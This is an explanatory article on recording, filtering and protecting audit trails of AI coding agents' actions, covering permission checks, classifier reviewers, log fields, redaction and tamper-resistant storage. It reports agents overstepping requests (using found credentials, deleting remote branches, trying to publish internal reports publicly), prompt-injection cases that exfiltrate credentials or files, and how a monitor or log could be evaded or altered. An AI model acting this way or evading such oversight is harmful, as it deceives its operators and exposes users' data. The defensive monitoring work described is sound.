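# Audit Trails and Alert Filtering for AI Agent Actions

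## How an agent's action is attempted, allowed or blocked

An audit trail for an AI agent is an ordered record, kept for later review, of the actions the agent attempted, whether each was allowed or blocked, and the results. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human direction at each step. Each tool call is one action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file edit, a web request or a message. Alert filtering means choosing which records a person looks at and in what order.

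Both practices come from ordinary computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record complete enough to reconstruct a sequence of events from start to result. The definition from ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, includes attempted accesses as well as completed ones. Attempts matter with agents because a blocked agent usually tries something else.

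Most of the public detail concerns two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. They are a good source on how the controls work, but a weaker one on how effective the controls are. Both agents are also among the more tightly controlled. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that some had several layers of control and others had essentially none.

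### From the tool call to the result

Suppose an agent has just changed some code and will next run the project's tests. The model cannot run anything itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, here the shell tool and the command `npm test`. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then makes its next request, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason.

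An operator can intervene in an agent's tool call between the request and its execution. But web search and a few other tools can run on Anthropic's servers, and the operator's application then usually receives the request and the result together, after the call has run. In that case, the operator chooses whether to enable the tool but normally cannot stop an individual call.

For calls that do pass through the harness, Anthropic's developer documentation gives a fixed order of checks:

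| Check, in order | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | A program the developer wrote to run before each action | Can block; its approval does not exempt the call from deny and ask rules |
| Deny rules | Users or administrators, in advance | Block, whatever the session's mode |
| Ask rules | Users or administrators, in advance | Send the call for approval, or block it if the mode permits no prompts |
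| Permission mode | Whoever chose the mode for the session | Allows nearly everything left, allows only file operations, hands the call to a classifier, or passes it on |
| Allow rules | Users or administrators, in advance | Allow |
| Approval | A person, or a program written to answer in a person's place | Allow or block |

If no rule mentions tests and the session is in manual mode, `npm test` reaches the last row and a person sees an approval prompt. The prompt shows the command and offers a yes, a no, and a yes that also creates a standing rule. If the person chooses the standing rule, the harness saves it and runs the command without a prompt in later sessions in the same repository, so identical commands can be allowed by a person in one session and by a saved rule in another.

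The harness, not the model, enforces these rules. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but do not change what the harness permits. Deny rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules, however specific each rule is. A broad ban on a cloud provider's command-line tool therefore also blocks the one harmless listing command that somebody allowed. The type of ban also affects what appears in the audit trail. Banning an entire tool removes it from the model's context, so the model doesn't normally attempt to use it and there is nothing to record. Banning only some uses leaves the tool available, and each forbidden attempt produces a block.

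Rules of this kind match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that they are not a security boundary around a program, because a differently written command can run the same program. A firmer limit is the sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, while the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, Codex's commands can write only inside the working directory and cannot reach the network. A test suite that stays within those limits runs without a prompt, but one that has to download a package needs approval to leave the sandbox.

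Administrators can decide some of these requests in advance and may know nothing about the task a rule ends up blocking. OpenAI (2026) reports that the managed network policy it uses internally allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and that users cannot override the settings administrators impose.

The approver is increasingly a classifier, a model that judges whether an action should go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that allows file reads and searches without review, along with edits inside the project, which can be inspected through version control. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web fetches and file operations outside the project. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for individual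 and team plans from August 2026, and Anthropic's later documentation lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system for Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent decides on requests to cross the sandbox boundary that would otherwise wait for a person.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on what the classifier should see. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool outputs so that hostile text in a web page can't reach it. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer receives a compact transcript that typically includes the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, and it can also make read-only checks. Neither classifier sees the agent's hidden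 reasoning. An approval from either one means that the action looked acceptable on the evidence available to it, and an investigator may have more evidence later.

After a block, the harness sometimes asks the user what to do next, but more often it returns the block to the agent as a tool result, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user how to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the process if there is no person to ask. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three blocks in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A Codex user can overrule a block for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks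 the retry and can still refuse it.

Some blocks involve no judgement of danger. When a Codex review times out, the action does not run, and OpenAI has the harness inform the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. *Harness Engineering* found that when Claude Code's sub-agents (helper agents that take on part of a task) run in the background, requests that would otherwise prompt a person are blocked instead. A count of blocked actions that includes both these blocks and real refusals is a poor measure of how dangerous the agent's behaviour was.

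An allowed action can still fail. The tests may crash, or the sandbox may refuse a connection halfway through a permitted command, so Codex can log the decision and the result as separate events. In auto mode, a probe also scans the result for text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent and, if it finds any, attaches a warning before the agent reads the result.

### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

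*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how actions divide among these routes with figures from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review. The other 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer agent approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

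In manual approval mode, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. Three interruptions instead of 720 is a 240-fold reduction, in line with the "roughly 200x" that the post claims for Auto-review in general. OpenAI labels the snapshot illustrative and adds that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox configuration. For example, an administrator who widens the sandbox moves actions out of the 720 and into the 9,280 without changing what the agent does. Users can have a similar effect with their own rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word `python`, and such commands can then run outside the sandbox without review.

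The reviewer is separate from the main agent because training optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a proposed action should run. However, it sees only the actions proposed to it. A model hiding its intent could word a request to look benign or act entirely inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against this.

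The snapshot counts decisions, so it does not show that seven actions were dangerous and 9,993 were safe. It also does not show how many of the 713 approvals were errors, how many of the 7 denials stopped something harmless, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions damaged files the agent was free to change. An audit trail that kept only denials would have seven entries, and one that kept only reviewed requests would omit nearly 93% of the agent's actions.

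### Where the harm comes from

When an action turns out to be harmful, the investigator has to work out why the agent attempted it. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons.

The agent may be overeager, working on the user's actual goal but going further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it came across or deleting something that was in the way. It may misjudge how far the effects reach, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a file, web page or tool output that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

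Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* includes the user among the sources of risk. A user may deliberately direct the agent to do harm, or may carelessly ask it to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command they don't understand.

Some incidents are hard to place in just one of these categories. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository (separate lines of work stored on a shared server). Anthropic files this under overeagerness, but "honest mistake" would fit about as well. A harder case comes from an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that read like routine task instructions, and the employee ran it. One step sent cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic treats the case as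 prompt injection. The instruction came from the user, as it would in user misuse, but the user was the victim.

Anthropic's position is that the defence is to block the action, whatever caused it, but the cause matters a lot afterwards. An overeager agent probably needs narrower permissions or clearer instructions. If the agent followed text planted in a page, investigators need to search for every other session that read that page. Deliberate misuse is a matter for the user's employer. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on auto mode, mainly distinguishes accidental damage from prompt injection, and worries more about injection. That seems right, at least for triage (the first sorting of alerts into those to close, watch or investigate), because the adversary behind an injection may try again.

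A log can sometimes show whether an agent was hijacked or was following its user's instructions, but only if it records what the user asked and what the agent had just read, as well as the calls it made. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. OpenAI reports that its agent logs help explain intent because they include the original request, tool activity, approval decisions and results.

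### Prompts, records and alerts

An approval prompt holds up an action until somebody answers, so the action does not run if nobody does. An alert usually comes after the action and goes to a reviewer who may never have met the user. If nobody responds to it, the action's effects remain. Prompts are therefore the stronger control in principle, but each one interrupts someone, and people who answer a great many of them tend to stop reading them.

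Every attempted action can leave a record, but the record becomes part of an alert only when a rule, model or person flags it for investigation. At OpenAI, the alert may come from endpoint security software, which is separate from the agent and monitors employees' computers. When this software reports that Codex did something unusual, the security team uses the agent's own records to help judge whether the action was expected, a benign mistake or something to escalate.

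A team whose agents take 10,000 actions could record all of them but would have time to read only a handful of the records. It has to decide what to record about each action before anyone knows which actions will matter. It also has to decide which records a person should read first.

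## What to record for each attempted action

A system can record an agent's action when the agent requests it, when something allows or blocks it, and when it finishes. Logging only at the end misses every action that never finishes, such as a blocked command, a command that crashed the machine, or a request still waiting for an answer when someone closed the laptop. It is safer to write separate records for the attempt, the decision and the result, each with the same call identifier.

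*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, analyzes authorization one tool call at a time, because identity, intent, permission and policy all have to come together in each call. It describes a call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the argument, the delegated scope, the session, and the evidence of where the instruction came from. An audit trail needs to record all of this, plus the decision, the result and the cost.

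### Attempt, decision and result

With three linked records, a missing one is informative:

| Records present | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| Attempt only | The session ended while the request was waiting for a decision |
| Attempt and block | The action did not run |
| Attempt and allow | The action is still running, or something stopped the harness before it finished |
| Attempt, allow, failed result | The action ran into an error, perhaps after changing something |
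| Attempt, allow, successful result | The action ran to the end |

The third row is the most worrying, because a command that wipes a disk or crashes its own machine can leave that pattern. It does so only if a record of the attempt was saved to disk, or preferably to another computer, before the command started. Databases take the same precaution when they write a change to a log before applying it.

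The standard exports of coding agents do not guarantee this order. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on Claude Code, the software buffers events and sends them every five seconds by default. If the process is killed, any events still in the buffer are lost. A shorter interval reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the collector (the server that receives the records) is unreachable, Claude Code drops the data and the agent keeps running, with no error in the application unless the developer has asked for one. Codex also sends its events in batches. OpenAI adds that a command-line session with network access turned off cannot reach a collector, so a strict sandbox can block the agent's telemetry.

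Claude Code also has no separate event for the attempt. It logs `tool_decision` when a call is accepted or rejected and `tool_result` when the tool finishes. A rejected call produces no `tool_result`. A developer can record the attempt with a hook, a program that runs before the other permission checks. The hook receives the call identifier that appears on both events, so it only needs to write one line to disk before returning.

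Keeping the records separate also preserves both the command the agent asked for and the command that ran. These can differ in Claude Code because the permission decision can rewrite a tool's input. A single merged record would probably keep only one of them.

### The fields

| Field | Question it answers | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did this happen? | All |
| Sequence number | Which came first, if two records share a time? | All |
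| Session | What else happened in the same run? | All |
| Person | On whose behalf did the agent act? | Attempt |
| Agent and parent agent | Which agent asked, and which agent gave it the work? | Attempt |
| Triggering request | What instruction set this off? | Attempt |
| Tool | What kind of action was it? | Attempt |
| Parameters | What exactly would it have done? | Attempt, and result if they changed |
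| Destination | Where would the data have gone? | Attempt |
| Decision | Did the action go ahead? | Decision |
| Decider | Was it a person, a rule, a classifier or a hook? | Decision |
| Rule and version | Which policy applied, as it stood at the time? | Decision |
| Result | Did it finish, and what did it change? | Result |
| Cost | What did it use up? | Result |

Several of these are harder to fill in correctly than they look.

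Each record needs both a timestamp and a sequence number. Claude Code numbers its events, but the counter restarts from zero in each new process. A resumed session keeps its identifier but runs in a new process, so a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by time and using the counter only to order events with the same timestamp.

The person field can easily hold the wrong identity. If a developer signs in with a Claude account, Claude Code attaches that account to every event. If the developer uses a bare API key or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the events carry only installation and session identifiers, and the organisation has to add the name. The problem is worse when an application serves many customers through one credential, because by default its events identify only the service. The developer has to attach the customer's identity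 to each request. Otherwise, if a support agent issues a wrong refund, nobody can tell from its events which customer asked for it.

Sub-agents add steps between the person and the action. Claude Code can export traces, which are nested, timed records. A sub-agent's calls appear under the call that started the sub-agent, so an investigator can follow the whole chain as one tree. Traces are still in beta and are off by default.

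Claude Code links each action to the request that triggered it by giving every prompt an identifier and attaching it to all events until the next prompt. One search then returns everything that followed from a single instruction. Claude Code also logs a prompt event for turns it starts itself, so an identifier doesn't prove that a person typed anything.

The destination should have its own field, even though it often appears in the parameters. A reviewer can't easily find every upload to one site if the address is inside hundreds of differently written shell commands, and a command that runs a script may not contain the address at all. A network proxy, a program that outgoing connections must pass through, can record the address actually contacted. In *feat(network-proxy): add embedded OTEL policy audit logging*, the OpenAI developer mcgrew-oai (2026) made Codex's proxy log an event for each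 policy decision, with the outcome (allow, deny or ask), the part of the system that decided, and a reason.

One request can produce several of these proxy events. In the proxy's limited mode, a request can pass the domain check and then fail the method check, which produces an allow event followed by a deny event. An analyst who counted only the allows would count this blocked request as successful. One commit in the same change removed the `attempt_id` field, so analysts probably have to match these events by session, address and time.

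The decider field is the weakest part of Claude Code's decision event. It has separate values for a person's one-time approval, an approval that creates a standing rule, a rejection, a dismissed prompt and a hook's decision. Everything else is recorded as `config`: project settings, personal rules, company policy, command-line flags, the permission mode, an earlier grant in the same session, inherently safe tools, and some failures of the approval prompt. The event doesn't show which of these applied. Auto mode is a permission mode, so its classifier's decisions probably appear as `config` too. If they do, the event can't distinguish the classifier's decisions from those made by a fixed rule, and a team auditing the classifier needs another source.

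The labels also depend on how Claude Code is running. When a person creates a standing rule in the interactive terminal, that choice is labeled as the user's decision, and later actions that match the rule are labeled `config`. In sessions driven by another program, both are labeled as the user's decision, so a count of human approvals from those sessions will be too high.

Neither product's documented decision events include the rule and its version. If an administrator allows uploads to a supplier's site on Monday and withdraws permission on Wednesday, an upload made on Tuesday will look like a breach on Thursday unless the record includes the version in force on Tuesday. Claude Code has a partial substitute. It can log a digest (a short fingerprint) of the company-managed settings when a session starts and again when those settings change. Machines with the same digest run the same policy.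 Administrators have to turn the digest on, and it does not cover the rules that developers save for themselves.

A successful result means only that the tool finished without an error. Recording the size and duration of the output helps a little, but recording a pointer to the actual change helps much more. For example, with detailed logging on, Claude Code logs the identifier of a successful `git commit`, which an investigator can use to retrieve the exact edit.

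Cost is also hard to assign to a single action. Claude Code estimates the dollar cost of each request to the model, and one request may lead to several tool calls or none. The prompt identifier can be used to add up the cost of a whole instruction, but dividing that total among actions requires an assumption. The estimate also covers only model usage. If an agent rents a server for $300, that figure has to come from the tool's result or the cloud provider's bill. A schema should record model costs and the money an action spends separately, because cost is later used as a signal for ranking.

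### What Claude Code and Codex export

Both products export their records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending such data to a collector the organisation chooses. The defaults below are the ones the two companies documented in 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Off until enabled | Off until enabled |
| User's prompt | Length; text is opt-in | Length; text is opt-in |
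| Approval decision | Accept or reject, with its source | Approved or denied, by configuration or user |
| Tool arguments | Opt-in, mostly with size limits | Part of the log export |
| Tool output | Opt-in, through traces or raw API logs | A snippet in the log export |
| Network allow or deny | No dedicated event | An event per decision, if the managed proxy is running |
| Cost | Estimated dollars per model request | Token counts, no dollar figure |

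Enabling export therefore exposes different material in each product. By default, Claude Code sends mostly metadata, such as tool names, sizes, durations and outcomes, and an administrator has to turn on each type of content separately. It also replaces the names of user-configured outside tools with a generic label until detailed logging is on. Codex hides the prompt text by default but includes tool arguments and output in its tool events, and OpenAI advises treating both as sensitive. An administrator who switches products and expects the same defaults will export either more content than expected or less.

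OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* also lists the sandbox and approval settings among the details attached to Codex events. These settings are worth recording in any schema, since the same command carries much less risk in a closed sandbox than outside one.

Neither product's metrics can replace these events. Metrics are running totals, such as tokens used or tools called, and AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* describes how to feed them into a dashboard. A dashboard might show that Codex made 400 tool calls in an hour when it normally makes 50. Codex's metrics include the tool's name, such as `shell`, but not the command, so someone still has to look up the individual events.

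### What happened and why

Ordinary security software already records much of what an agent does to a computer. OpenAI points out that these logs "mostly answer what happened", for example that a process started, a file changed, or a program tried to open a connection. They don't record why the agent took those actions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack scenario in *Clawed and Dangerous*. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent issues filed against a software project and update the documentation. One of the issues contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the repository's history. Every tool call in the log looks legitimate, as in the poisoned-result case that Anthropic warns about.

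This hypothetical scenario is a useful test of the default exports. An investigator would need the developer's request and the text of the issue, and Claude Code's default export includes neither. Codex's would leave out the request but include a snippet of the tool's output, which might not reach as far as the hidden instructions. Adding agent telemetry to security logs doesn't show why an agent acted unless someone has also chosen to keep some content. OpenAI evidently chose to, since the sample configuration it published with its account of running Codex internally turns on prompt logging.

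Full logging still leaves out the agent's private reasoning. Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking even from its raw API logs, whatever the settings. The closest substitute is the agent's visible text, including the short description it attaches to a shell command, but a planted instruction could have influenced that too.

### A blocked upload and its sequel

In the invented example below, a user asks an agent to share a script with colleagues. The agent first tries a public text-sharing site, one that OpenAI's sample configuration blocks. Every record also includes the session, the agent and the request identifier.

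| No. | Time | Call | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02 | – | Request | D. Osei: "Share the cleanup script with the data team" |
| 2 | 10:14:20 | A | Attempt | Shell: upload `cleanup.sh` to pastebin.com |
| 3 | 10:14:20 | A | Decision | Blocked by company rule "public paste sites", version 12 |
| 4 | 10:14:31 | B | Attempt | Shell: copy `cleanup.sh` to the internal team drive |
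| 5 | 10:14:31 | B | Decision | Allowed by company rule "team drive", version 12 |
| 6 | 10:14:32 | B | Result | Success in 0.2 seconds; 4 KB written |

If the company kept only allowed actions, it would have records 4 to 6, in which an agent copies a small file to an internal drive, which nobody would find suspicious. The company would not learn that the agent first tried to share the file on the public internet, or that only one rule stopped it. If fifty other agents tried the same thing that week, the company would miss that too and have no reason to instruct its agents on where to share files.

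If the company recorded only blocked actions, it would have only records 2 and 3. The reviewer would see a failed leak attempt and have to guess whether the agent then gave up, asked the user or found another route. The other route was harmless in this example. But if outside contractors could read the team drive and the script contained a password, the password would have reached them through an action the company didn't record.

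Record 1 also matters because it shows that Osei asked for the script to go to the data team, so the public upload went beyond the request. If Osei had written "put it on pastebin so the supplier can see it", records 2 and 3 would be unchanged, but the problem would be that an employee didn't know the policy.

Under Claude Code's defaults, the record of this sequence includes only a prompt of 43 characters, a rejected shell call, and an accepted shell call that succeeded, without the site, the script or the drive.

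The block could also have come from a network proxy. The shell command would have started and then failed when it tried to connect, so the tool events would show only that it was allowed and then failed. Only the proxy's event would show that a policy had stopped it. A team that relies on tool events alone would classify the attempt as an ordinary error.

### Content, metadata and secrets

The benefits of recording content have to be weighed against the risk of collecting sensitive data. Shell commands can contain passwords and access keys, file edits can contain customer records, and prompts can contain anything an employee types. An audit trail with full parameters gathers all of this in one place, often where more people can read it than could read the original files. Anthropic warns that detailed logs can contain the same sensitive material as the session itself, and advises enabling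 detailed logging only if the collector is approved to hold that material.

For its own staff, OpenAI separated the data by purpose. *feat(otel): safe tracing* (owenlin0, 2026) explains that the company's security logs deliberately include arguments, outputs and sometimes prompts, while its engineers need traces only to find out what was slow. Codex had sent both through one stream of events, so turning on traces could accidentally expose prompt text to the engineers. Now that the two are separate, traces keep durations, counts, sizes and error types, but omit prompt text, arguments, outputs, account identity and the computer's name.

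An audit trail should probably store metadata separately from content. A broad group of reviewers can work from metadata on every action. A second store, linked by the call identifier, can hold the prompts, parameters and outputs for the few people who investigate. The content can also be deleted sooner than the metadata.

Redaction (removing or masking sensitive values) can happen on the developer's machine or at the collector. Masking on the machine is safer because the secret never leaves it. Masking at the collector is easier to manage centrally, but it depends on rules that match the data exactly. For example, recent versions of Claude Code send the prompt text under two attribute names, `prompt` and `prompt_text`. A rule that masks only `prompt` would leave a complete copy in `prompt_text`.

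Size limits also remove content, without anyone choosing what is removed. Claude Code's general record of tool arguments truncates any value longer than 512 characters and holds about 4,000 characters in all, although it records shell commands in full. A harmful line at the end of a long file could therefore be missing from the record. It helps to mark each truncated value and store its original length, as Claude Code does for tool output in its traces.

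A common compromise is to replace a sensitive value with its hash. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string, always gives the same string for the same input, and can't practically be reversed. An analyst can therefore see that the same value appeared in two records without seeing the value. In the worked example, recording a hash of `cleanup.sh` on both calls would let the analyst confirm that the agent copied the same file it had tried to post.

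A plain hash gives almost no protection to a value that somebody can guess, such as a name, a phone number or a weak password. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers. At a billion hashes a second, which a single modern graphics card can exceed, an attacker could hash them all in ten seconds and look for a match. For staff email addresses, the attacker only needs to hash the ones in the company directory. A plain hash protects a long random key reasonably well, because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values and trying them all at the same speed would take around 10²² years.

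Anthropic's Claude Code leaves the digest of the managed settings out of its telemetry unless an administrator opts in, because a short policy "can be recovered by hashing guesses". It replaces the names of third-party plugins with hashes, so that a company can count the plugins without listing them. Anyone with access to the records and a list of published plugins could probably work out the names by hashing each one on the list.

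A keyed hash is the usual remedy for attacks that guess hashed values. It mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker without the key can't test guesses, but equal values still produce equal strings that an analyst can match. The key must be stored outside the log, and anyone who holds it can still test guesses. For passwords and access keys, it is simpler to record only that a secret was present and what kind it was.

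### How much storage this takes

Suppose 500 developers each run agents that attempt 400 actions a day, or 200,000 actions altogether. Each action produces three records, with about 1 KB of metadata per record and a combined content size of *c*. Daily storage is then 200,000 × (3 KB + *c*). These figures are assumptions, as is a year of 250 working days. The estimate excludes the effects of compression, search indexes and backup copies.

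| What the company keeps | Content per action | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0 | 0.6 GB | 150 GB |
| Typical parameters and output | 10 KB | 2.6 GB | 650 GB |
| Content near Claude Code's default limits | 64 KB | 13.4 GB | 3.4 TB |

The last row assumes that every action fills both the 4 KB allowance for arguments and the 60 KB that Claude Code's traces allow for an output. Even in that unusual case, a year of records would fit on one ordinary hard disk. Commercial log services charge far more per gigabyte than a disk costs, so the bill may still matter, but at these volumes storage is a poor reason to leave allowed actions out of the log. Privacy is a much better reason to limit what each record contains.

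Raw API logs are the exception. Each request to the model contains the conversation so far, so a log of complete requests stores the early messages repeatedly. If a session makes *n* requests and each adds *k* KB to the conversation, the log totals *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 KB. With 100 requests and 5 KB each, that is about 25 MB, compared with 0.5 MB for storing each addition once. Four such sessions a day for each of the 500 developers would produce roughly 12.6 TB a year. Claude Code can write these complete requests to files, which are useful for reconstructing exactly what the model received. For routine auditing, storing each addition once preserves nearly the same evidence in a fiftieth of the space.

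## Keeping the record complete and hard to alter

Well-chosen fields don't help if an action leaves no record or if the agent can edit the record. The risk of both problems depends largely on where an organisation records actions. A record made close to the agent holds the most information about what the agent was trying to do, but it is the easiest for the agent to change.

### Five places to record an action

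| Place | What a record there covers | What it misses | Could the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Whatever the agent writes about its own work | Anything the agent leaves out or gets wrong | Yes |
| Harness | Each tool call, the decision and the request behind it | What a script does once it has started | Yes, if it can write to the harness's files or settings |
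| Network proxy | Connections that pass through it, from any program | Changes on the computer itself, and usually the content of encrypted traffic | Not if the proxy runs outside the agent's reach |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | Actions blocked before they ran, the reason for an action, and activity inside a virtual machine | Usually only with administrator rights |
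| Receiving service | Requests that arrived and what they changed | Anything that stayed on the computer, and often whether a person or an agent sent the request | Only if its credentials cover the service's logs |

A progress file that the agent keeps in the project folder is an example of the first row. It can show an investigator what the agent took its task to be. But an agent that misread its instructions will probably describe the misreading as the task, so the file is weak evidence of what the agent did.

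The harness is the best single place to record an agent's actions, because the user's request, the tool call and the decision all pass through it. It often has the only record of a blocked action, since no program started. Its main weakness is that it records each call but not everything the call does. If an agent runs `python migrate.py` and the script deletes 300 files, the harness records one shell command. The operating system can record all 300 deletions, but not the request that led to them.

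Harness records can also miss what happens before the agent starts work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the code came from the settings of a project the user had just downloaded. The model hadn't requested it, so a log of tool calls probably wouldn't have included it. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read a project's settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

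If the harness keeps its records on the same computer as the agent, the sandbox is their main protection. A command that can write only to the project folder can't edit a log stored elsewhere. But Anthropic points out that Claude Code decides command by command whether to apply the sandbox, and that hidden instructions or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside it. That command has the user's permissions, so it can edit any log the user can. It is safer to send each record immediately to another computer, where the agent doesn't have permission to change it. The agent could still turn off logging for later actions, so reviewers should treat any attempt to do so as a high priority.

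A proxy is harder for the agent to tamper with, but one that checks only destinations can miss a theft. Anthropic describes a case in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic's own service. A log of destinations would have shown only ordinary traffic to Anthropic.

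The receiving service's logs would not have revealed the problem either. Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other client, so they would have logged a valid upload to a valid account. Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying Cowork's own session token. The proxy had to run on the agent's side of the connection, because a request's origin could only be established there, but this puts it closer to the agent it is meant to check.

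Services face a similar problem when people let agents use their passwords and keys. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, says this is common and leaves gaps in accountability. If an agent signs in as D. Osei, the service's log will show that Osei did whatever the agent did. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, though they caution that the survey may not be representative.

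### Cowork and endpoint security software

Companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, a common kind of security software, could not monitor activity inside it. Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, files and list of running programs. This protected the rest of the computer from Claude, but it also meant the EDR software could detect only that a virtual machine was running, not what the programs inside it were doing.

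Anthropic's current mitigation is to let administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which it says is "not the same as live monitoring". EDR software can stop a program while it is running, but an administrator who retrieves a log an hour later can only find out what happened. It probably matters more for an audit trail that the logs come from Cowork itself, so a fault in its logging would affect the only detailed record. EDR software would have provided a second record that did not depend on Anthropic's code.

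Anthropic has since moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. The main agent program now runs outside it because any failure while the virtual machine was starting had made the whole product unusable. Local tool servers, programs that connect the agent to other software, also moved out, partly because they were harder to audit inside. Security software can presumably observe these parts now, but the code Claude writes and runs, which a security team would most want to watch, stays inside the virtual machine.

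The isolation is probably worth the lost visibility for most users, since it limits the damage even when no one is watching. But the lost visibility may be a reason not to use the product if a company's compliance rules require it to monitor every endpoint.

Isolation can protect records as well as hide activity. Anthropic says that two of the six main isolation mechanisms it lists for Cowork's virtual machine would survive even if Claude gained full administrator rights inside it, because software outside the machine enforces them. By the same reasoning, an agent with those rights could edit a log stored inside the virtual machine, but not one that the host computer writes outside it.

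### Counting the missing records

An organisation can measure how complete its audit trail is by comparing it with a log that the agent does not control. Pushes to a company's code server are a good place to start, because every successful push leaves a record on the server. The test has four steps:

1. Take a week of pushes made with the agents' credentials from the server's log.
2. Look for each one in the audit trail, matching by repository and commit identifier.
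3. Divide the number matched by the number on the server to get the coverage.
4. Sort the unmatched pushes by computer and by cause.

Suppose the server lists 1,000 pushes and the audit trail has records of 940, so coverage is 94%. Of the 60 missing pushes, 35 come from one laptop where nobody turned on export, and 20 come from scripts that the harness recorded only by name. The other 5 have no explanation and need investigating. The overall figure doesn't show that coverage on that laptop was zero, so it's worth calculating coverage for each computer separately.

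Pushes recorded in the audit trail should also be checked against the server. If the trail shows a successful push that the server doesn't have, either the recorded result was wrong or the code went to a different server.

A network proxy can serve as the independent log for outgoing connections, but its entries may not match the agent's commands one to one. Installing one software package may open dozens of connections, so an analyst has to match each connection to the command that was running at the time. This requires the computers' clocks to agree.

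Both versions of the test require agents to have their own credentials. If agents push code under their developers' names, the server's log mixes their pushes with the developers' own, and nobody can tell how many agent pushes the audit trail should contain.

This comparison can't find an action that is missing from both logs. To detect such gaps, the organisation can have test agents carry out a known list of actions on randomly chosen computers, then check which actions were recorded in the central store. The list should include actions that a rule will block and sessions that end abruptly, because their records are easy to lose. If all *n* test actions appear, the true rate of missing records is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or below about 1% for 300 actions. This estimate applies only to ordinary faults affecting actions like those on the list, and doesn't cover an agent that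 deliberately hides what it does.

### Append-only storage and hash chaining

Two common ways to protect existing records are append-only storage and hash chaining. Append-only storage lets you add new records but not change or delete old ones. Anyone who can turn that setting off can get around the protection, so neither the agent nor the developer whose account it uses should have that right. Hash chaining can reveal changes but does not prevent them.

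In a hash chain, each record is stored with a hash computed from that record and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a public hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table applies this to three records based on the blocked upload described earlier. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| i | Record i | h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attempt: upload `cleanup.sh` to pastebin.com | 7c1e |
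| 2 | Decision: blocked | 91ab |
| 3 | Attempt: copy `cleanup.sh` to the team drive | e40d |

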